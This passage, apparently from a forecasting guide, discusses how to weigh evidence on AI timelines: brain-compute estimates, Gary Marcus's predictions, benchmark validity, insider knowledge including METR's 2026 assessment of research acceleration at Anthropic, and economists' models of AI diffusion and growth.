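Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method and found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

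The plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, which sounds too wide for forecasting. But if available computing starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year, it reaches a level B after log(B/C₀)/log(g) years. The gap between the dates for a low estimate B₁ and a high estimate B₂ is therefore:

gap in years = log(B₂/B₁)/log(g)

The table applies this to three growth rates that Epoch AI has estimated.

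| What is growing | Growth per year | Gap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ | Gap between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, on the trend Epoch AI projected in 2024 | 4-fold | 7 years | 10 years |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold | 10 years | 15 years |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.4-fold | 27 years | 41 years |

As long as companies keep increasing their spending, a huge disagreement about the brain moves the forecast date by only seven to ten years. If spending stopped growing and only value for money improved, the same disagreement would move it by 27 years. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* does a similar calculation with prices. It estimated that matching the brain's internal communication would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and its guess was that prices would fall tenfold every four years. On those figures,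 a computer costing $100 an hour would match the brain in seven to fourteen years.

For running an AI system, most of these dates have already passed. In 2020, ten chips costing about $10,000 each could together do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the world's total exceeded even Carlsmith's 10²¹. According to Dettmers (2015), the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted brain-level computing power by 2020 and human-level AI by 2030. The first date looks about right on Carlsmith's estimate. Whether the second is right depends on the software.

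Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and 10¹⁹ to learn how, a billion times as many. One crude estimate assumes that training an AI system takes as much computing as a brain does in its first 30 years, or about a billion seconds. That comes to between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶, which is above that range, yet it fell well short of a capable adult at many kinds of work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timeline model, which drew on Carlsmith's work, needed further assumptions about training that couldn't come from neuroscience.

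### What current methods might lack

In 2017 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that neural networks learned too differently from people. People learn quickly because they understand early how objects and other people behave, build models of what causes what, and combine old ideas in new ways. The networks of the time mostly found patterns in large amounts of data. Forecasters can't get a date from this argument, but they can use it to design a test, which is to put an AI system in an unfamiliar situation without instructions and see how quickly it learns.

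The AI researcher François Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests along these lines. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about new problems without relying on prior knowledge. The third version puts the AI in small games with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize also reports the cost per task, because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence.

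According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. It is now hard to maintain that AI can't solve unfamiliar puzzles. Faisal credits the gains to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, so critics may have been right that earlier methods lacked something. If so, researchers supplied it within a year or so, and anyone who had inferred a long timeline from the criticism would have been wrong.

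### Marcus's predictions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that making neural networks bigger won't produce general intelligence. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite investments of about half a trillion dollars. His forecast is hard to score because AI companies have added other methods while building bigger models.

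Marcus has often supported the argument with examples of mistakes. In January 2020 he listed easy problems that the language model GPT-2 got wrong. GPT-3 could solve most of them two years later, according to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those within another year. The mistakes were real, but they gave little indication of how long later models would keep making them.

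Some of Marcus's other predictions are easier to check.

| Prediction | Standing |
|---|---|
| Testers will quickly find many GPT-4 failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning | The opponent declined the bet because he agreed |
| AI won't be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Right |
| No single system will do more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Methods that can verify their answers will help more in mathematics than elsewhere | Right so far, in Marcus's own judgement |
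| Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI mathematicians is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

The GPT-4 bet, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, couldn't have settled anything, since both sides expected the same result. The prediction about AI smarter than any human was a reply to Elon Musk, and in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes an offer to raise the stakes to $10 million. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged Marcus's prediction about the ten tasks correct and Musk's forecast mostly false, but rejecting Musk's forecast took no special knowledge of minds.

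Marcus's dispute with Schmidt, a former head of Google, is more revealing. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), Schmidt said AI-based "world class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. He reasoned that mathematics needs no data from the real world, so AI can keep improving at it with more electricity. Todd reports that Marcus dismissed the forecast. But a year and two days after the interview's date, an AI model settled a problem that had been open since 1939 (Roytburg, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "World class mathematician" is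 a loose phrase, and mathematicians also choose which problems to work on, but Schmidt was much closer than Marcus.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the work for months, and that the work relied on the proof checker Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Fields such as biology have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which led to little outside chess. These are reasons to doubt that AI will soon do as well in other fields, but they don't justify the rejection of Schmidt's date. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that mathematics would benefit most from verifiable methods, for much the same reason Schmidt gave. He seems to have picked the right field but misjudged how soon the results would come.

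In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) objects to critics who name a new feat each time AI performs the last one, which he calls a "neverending shell game". Critics can avoid this by writing down their criteria beforehand, as Gary Marcus has done. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which Marcus wrote with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, sets out ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins their bet if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. He stands to lose $20,000 and win $2,000, so the bet favours him only if his chance of winning is above 91%. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If Marcus wins, he will have done no better than the generalists who agreed with him.

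### The argument that human behaviour is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a stronger claim: that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing required grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. They imagine an engineer who can draw examples of situations paired with what people did in them. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses acceptable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

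Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of acceptable behaviours in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε(n) is a small margin that depends on n, the size of the situation's description. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to succeed noticeably more often than that.

The proof is by contradiction. If an efficient method could always find such a program, it could also distinguish data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than a coin toss. Theorists know that this problem is intractable, so the method can't exist.

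Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. It allows the examples to follow almost any pattern a computer can generate, including patterns scrambled by a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. The proof would also imply that computers can't learn to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones, though they can do both. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this behaviour is hard to learn, even for methods well suited to it.

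Guerzhoy doesn't prove that human behaviour is feasible to learn, so the question remains open. Even a repaired theorem would concern how difficulty grows with problem size, and a forecaster couldn't infer from that what AI will be able to do in 2032. Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI systems built in the short run "decoys" at best, but if decoys did half of US office tasks, the office-work forecast would still come true.

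### Surveys of other specialists

One critic's record can't show how well cognitive scientists forecast in general, and surveys don't help much. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a 2012–2013 survey on when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 14 of the 170 respondents were psychologists or cognitive scientists, and three were biologists or neuroscientists. They compared the groups they had invited rather than disciplines. The median date for a 50% chance was 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2040 among people from conferences on general AI, and 2050 among both Greek AI researchers and the most-cited AI authors.

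A comparison by discipline would have been very rough anyway. If 7 of the 14 psychologists and cognitive scientists had expected such AI by 2050, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 24% to 76%. LEAP, the largest current panel, has no separate group for these disciplines.

The survey also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Cognitive science was the most common choice (48% of respondents), ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). Those last three have since driven most of the progress. Müller and Bostrom also describe a 2006 conference where half of the 89 people who answered thought that understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought would take at least a century or never happen. Anyone who assumed that AI required that understanding would have expected progress much too late.

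### What a test score measures

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English is less valid for people still learning the language, because it also tests their reading. AI tests can have the same problem.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a setup adapted to the provider's software, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when engineers changed two settings so that it retained its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol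 completed all six levels with OpenAI's setup, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup.

Suppose someone had given a 70% chance that GPT-6 Astra would score at least 90%. The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 with the adapted setup and 0.49 with the standard one. Stating the setup in the question would make the scoring unambiguous, but the forecaster would still need to know which result is better evidence of how well the model learns in new situations. A person who forgot most of their reasoning between moves would do badly at an unfamiliar game however well they reasoned, so the lower score may partly measure memory. The higher score may overstate how well the model would do where nobody had adapted the software for it. Trying both setups on other unfamiliar tasks would help show which score is the better guide.

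Cognitive scientists are trained to ask such questions, although in this case OpenAI's engineers found the problem. Cognitive scientists' expertise is more useful for interpreting results than for predicting dates. Before choosing a benchmark, a forecaster could ask them what else might raise or lower the score and what else a system with the ability being tested should be able to do.

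## Weighing what staff of AI companies know that others do not

OpenAI's engineers could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results at unfamiliar games because they knew how the company normally ran the model. Insiders often know such details before anyone else. The time spans in the table are rough guesses because companies differ and rarely publish the dates needed to confirm them.

| What insiders see | What it helps to forecast | How far ahead |
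|---|---|---|
| Finished models that the company hasn't released | what the next public models can do | weeks to several months |
| Results from training runs in progress | whether the next model will beat the trend | a few months |
| Small experiments with new methods | which methods may work at full size | perhaps a year, with many false alarms |
| Colleagues' use of AI at work | how much AI is speeding up research | several months |
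| Budgets, hiring, chip orders and release dates | the size and timing of later models | up to two years, unless managers change the plan |

Few employees see everything in the table, and almost none see a rival's results.

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company hasn't revealed the trades, so outsiders can't tell how accurate they were. The data platform Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It based this on the accounts' age, their trading history and the size of the bets, which can suggest insider trading but not prove it.

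A case from outside AI is better documented. Fortune (2026) reports that a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi, the market operator, fined the editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years. Someone who has seen a video before its release needs no forecasting skill to bet on its contents. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have courted insiders because insiders' bets carry a "signal". The signal is probably strongest on questions a company will soon decide itself, such as the date of a product launch.

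### Turning private evidence into a probability

Most inside information about AI is less conclusive than a finished video. Suppose outsiders give a 20% chance that a company will release a model with some new ability this year. An insider sees a training result that is four times as likely if the release is coming as if it isn't. The odds were 1 to 4, and multiplying them by four makes them even, so the insider should now say 50%.

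Given that evidence, a forecaster who states a probability p has an expected Brier score of 0.5(1 − p)² + 0.5p². An insider who correctly says 50% expects a score of 0.25. An overconfident insider who says 85% expects about 0.37, which is worse than the 0.34 of an outsider who doesn't know about the result and still says 20%. In this example, any insider who goes above 80% would expect a better score by repeating the outsiders' forecast.

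Overconfidence can also cancel out the benefit of inside information over many forecasts. Suppose results like this appear in 40% of the cases where a release is coming and 10% of the cases where it isn't. They then appear in 16% of all cases, and the right forecast is 50% when they appear and about 14% when they don't. A calibrated insider has an average Brier score of 0.143, compared with 0.160 for the outsider. An insider who makes the same forecasts but says 85% instead of 50% when the results appear averages 0.162.

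To know that the evidence is four times as likely when a release is coming as when one is not, the insider needs to know how often similar results have come to nothing. People remember experiments that led to products better than ones that did not. An insider who can describe the evidence and say roughly how often it has misled people is useful even without skill with probabilities, because a superforecaster can do the arithmetic.

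### Company leaders' forecasts

Leaders of AI companies see more inside information than almost anyone, and many of them forecast in public. Todd compared their forecasts in October 2026 with those of AI researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found that, for the most part, only the leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

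The leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and marked four as missed. Three of those came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI-written code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human. This is compatible with Todd's finding, because the ledger grades a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. It also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

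Amodei's forecast shows how much this matters. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). AI was not writing 90% of code by September 2025. But Anthropic later reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because its model Claude was writing it. If engineers still typed as much by hand as in 2024, they wrote an eighth of the code and Claude wrote about 88%. They were probably typing less, since Anthropic describes them as directing and reviewing, so Claude's share may well have been above 90%. Amodei would then have been right about his own company after 13 to 15 months, which is late but within Todd's allowance.

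He was less able to predict what programmers elsewhere would do, because that depended on how quickly their employers adopted AI. Anthropic also warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality.

Todd's allowance of six to 18 months comes from a period when AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. A habitual optimist with no inside information would also have done well during that period, so the leaders' record doesn't prove that their private knowledge helped. They also have a financial interest in persuading people that progress is fast.

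### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, outsiders got an unusually close look at what insiders know. That June, METR (2026) had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the model's limits, but METR thought the results fitted "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". Anthropic had shared only a little additional evidence.

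In a public report that August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anyone who read only the public wording could easily have pictured a much lower number.

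METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR saw forecasts for a future model but did not ask to try the unreleased models. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI for the work.

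Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Basis for the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
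| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main analysis understates the uncertainty because its interval covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa reports that most of the other choices fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

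AP (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't know how far the gains extend to messier work.

Inside information made a real difference in judging whether the pace of AI progress had changed. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change in pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend. METR dated each model from the day most of its developer's employees could use it, which put unreleased and public models on the same timeline.

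The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, though they had access to much the same evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

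### Whether the numbers fit together

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems hard to reconcile with a company progressing only twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why both could be true in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

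AI capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress, doubling the total without extra growth in compute requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour:

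speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

Tripling that speed with the same compute therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine after allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate. She then raises the figure to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

This shows that the two claims are compatible, but it only weakly supports either. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a discussion on wunan's LessWrong page cites earlier METR research in which people tended to overestimate how much AI sped up their work. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling algorithmic progress would take only about five times the labour.

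### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

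METR could at least say where a redaction mattered, so readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. Readers have some reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

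Anthropic's incentives were mixed too. A company that wants investors has reason to play up its progress. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly doubled progress that is plausibly due to AI, which gives it a reason to estimate slightly less than double. In a filing for its share sale, it said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

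### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

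Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. After METR's report, everyone in the group expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

That is a large revision for one uncertain estimate. If the group had truly believed that the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup was 4%, and METR's findings were five times as likely with such a speedup as without one, the chance would have risen to only 17%. For it to reach 50%, the findings would have to be 24 times as likely with the speedup as without it. A better defence of the revision is that the 4% came from a model that may have been wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

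They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research ability gave a date in 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing. Extending staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The agreement is less reassuring because all three methods depend heavily on information from Anthropic, and errors in it could shift all three dates in the same direction.

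Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that their research was speeding up. That seems partly right, but a company might say so whether or not it was true, so its statement is weak evidence. METR had less to gain from the claim, so it deserved more weight when METR made it.

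### What to ask insiders, and how to check

Insiders are most useful for questions about the present and the next few months. A forecaster could ask what the best internal model scores on a specific version of a test, how that model compares with the best public one, and when most employees began using it. On research speed, it is better to ask how many experiments the team finished this month and what delayed the others than to ask how much faster people feel they work with AI. If a company must rely on a staff survey, METR (2026) recommends a larger sample, better framing of the questions and finer answer options.

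For anything further ahead, the forecaster should ask insiders for their evidence as well as a probability. For example, the forecaster could ask how many earlier results looked this promising, and how many of those led to a released model within a year. Insiders have little advantage in predicting whether hospitals will buy the model or what Congress will do about it.

Once a model is public, outsiders can check some answers by running the same tests with the same settings. Before then, they usually depend on the company for access. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one employee, and had ten business days to use the model. That is enough to notice an implausible score, but probably not enough to explain why research is speeding up.

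A company could also give its dated forecasts in confidence to an outside body, which would publish and score them a year later. This would protect the company's secrets while they still mattered and gradually show whether its staff are calibrated. The company would need to submit every forecast it made that year, because otherwise it could submit only the ones its staff felt sure of.

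## Asking economists how fast AI will change output and jobs

Anthropic's staff can count the experiments they ran this month, but faster research there doesn't raise an insurance company's output until the insurer buys the resulting product and changes how its people work. Economists have studied such delays for about 70 years. They call the process diffusion, which includes both the spread of a technology and the changes people make to profit from it.

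### Why the gains come late

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches explained why hybrid corn, which gave bigger harvests, spread through Iowa years before it reached the American South. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each region, and seed companies began where they expected the best sales. Farmers then switched faster where the gain per acre was larger. Griliches described the share of a region's corn land planted with hybrids as an S-shaped curve:

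P(t) = K/(1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P(t) is the share in year t, K is the ceiling it approaches, a sets how early the spread begins, and b sets its speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years. In Iowa b was about 1, so most farmers switched within four or five years. A late start and a slow spread have different causes, so a forecaster should ask about them separately. A hospital may start late because nobody has connected an AI system to its patient records, then switch quickly once somebody has.

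Electricity raised manufacturing productivity strongly only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. That required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a working one. The historian Paul David argued in 1990 that this explained the delay. An office that uses AI to draft the same memos for the same chain of approvals is roughly like a factory that replaced its engine but kept the shafts.

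Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) measured how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention. Use of a technology grows fastest soon after it arrives, so they estimated when adoption began from the shape of each country's usage curve. The average delay was 45 years, though newer technologies spread faster. Because that average includes many poor countries and technologies that needed heavy construction, such as railways, adding 45 years to ChatGPT's release date would give a poor forecast of AI adoption.

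Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a further delay, the productivity J-curve, which comes partly from how statisticians measure output. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning the work. Measured output falls to 90 units, and productivity appears to drop by 10%. The firm has also produced a better way of working, but the national accounts mostly leave out its value. If the 100 workers later make 115 units, the statistics show a sudden gain but not the earlier investment that produced part of it.

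The J-curve is a good reason not to write off a technology just because productivity is flat. But people can also use it to excuse any disappointing result, since productivity would be just as flat if the redesign were a waste of money. An economist who cites it should be able to show that firms are making these investments and that the earliest ones are paying off.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of output:

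productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

| Input | Approximate value | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could do or speed up | 20% | judgements about models of GPT-4's generation |
| Portion of it that would be profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | a study of computer vision, combining business costs with the price of AI |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | experiments with early AI writing and customer-service tools |
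| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | a little over half | economic statistics |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6% of tasks, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of about 15%. The product of these two figures is a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

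Economists are the right people to ask about the formula and labour's share of costs, but they are no better placed than anyone else to say which tasks AI will be able to do in 2034. If AI could help with 60% of tasks, half of these were profitable to automate, and the average saving was 40% of total cost, the same formula would give 12% over ten years, about 17 times as much. The formula becomes less reliable for changes this large, because people would spend their money differently.

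*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, such as through research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields can make discoveries by using large amounts of computing, and that no count of automated office tasks would include this gain.

Acemoglu may since have become less sceptical. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that he said AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. A displaced job isn't the same as an automated task, so this doesn't contradict the 4.6%, but it is hard to get from 4.6% of tasks to 10% of jobs without assuming more capable AI.

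### Growth when AI does the research

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models that start from the opposite assumption, that AI can automate research as well as production. In a standard growth model, output depends on technology (A), machines and buildings (K) and labour (L):

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

With α at about a third, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, because there aren't enough people to run them. If machines can do all the work, labour drops out and the equation becomes Y = A × K. Doubling the machines now doubles output, and the growth rate is:

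growth = s × A − δ

Here s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. If $3 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, 20% of output is invested, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 1.7% a year. If technology doubles what the machinery produces, growth rises to 8.3%. Steady technological progress therefore keeps raising the growth rate.

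Automated research strengthens the effect. More output pays for more AI systems doing research, which improve technology faster, and that raises output again. If the first doubling of output took ten years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit within 20 years. Physical limits would stop this acceleration long before output became infinite. The acceleration also might never begin, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the number of AI systems doing research grows.

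These models are standard economics, and some sceptics of explosive growth accept them. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They argue that explosive growth requires fast automation throughout the economy, continued heavy spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investors, no hugely destructive cyberattacks, and automated research that greatly speeds up technology. Each could fail even if AI becomes as capable as its developers expect.

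The second condition matters because of bottlenecks. Suppose people must still do one of every five hours of work that a product takes today. Even if AI does the other four for free, the same workforce can make at most five times as much. A fivefold increase is growth of 11% a year if it takes 15 years and 4% a year if it takes 40. The yearly rate therefore depends on how quickly firms reorganise, which Griliches and David studied.

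Including bottlenecks in a model can lower its forecast a lot. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes a model by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Over 14 years, 4% is about 0.3 percentage points a year.

Moll and Imas recommend forecasting the level of output before the growth rate. A forecast that output will double in 15 years implies growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase implies 16.6%. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), by the economist Diane Coyle, cites scenarios from Anthropic with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, which would multiply output by 1.4, 2.2 and 8.6 over 15 years. Coyle complains that few such studies address what people would want the extra output for.

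### What each group expects

The table gives median forecasts from the survey by Karger and colleagues, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Participation is the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth 2045–49 | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | Participation if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
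| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists are cautious compared with AI experts but not compared with other economic forecasters. They forecast 2.5% growth for 2025–29, which was higher than eight of nine official and private forecasts, most of which were about 2%. The most common reason they gave for expecting only modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples.

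The medians also don't show how much more the AI experts' forecasts varied. Under rapid progress, the middle half of economists expected growth of 3.0% to 4.5% in the late 2040s, while the middle half of AI experts expected 3.1% to 10%. The lower forecasts in the two groups were therefore similar. The gap comes from the higher forecasts among AI experts, a quarter of whom expected growth of 10% or more.

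Economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. With about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs. Most of these people would have stopped looking for work, so a forecaster who watched only the unemployment rate would miss them.

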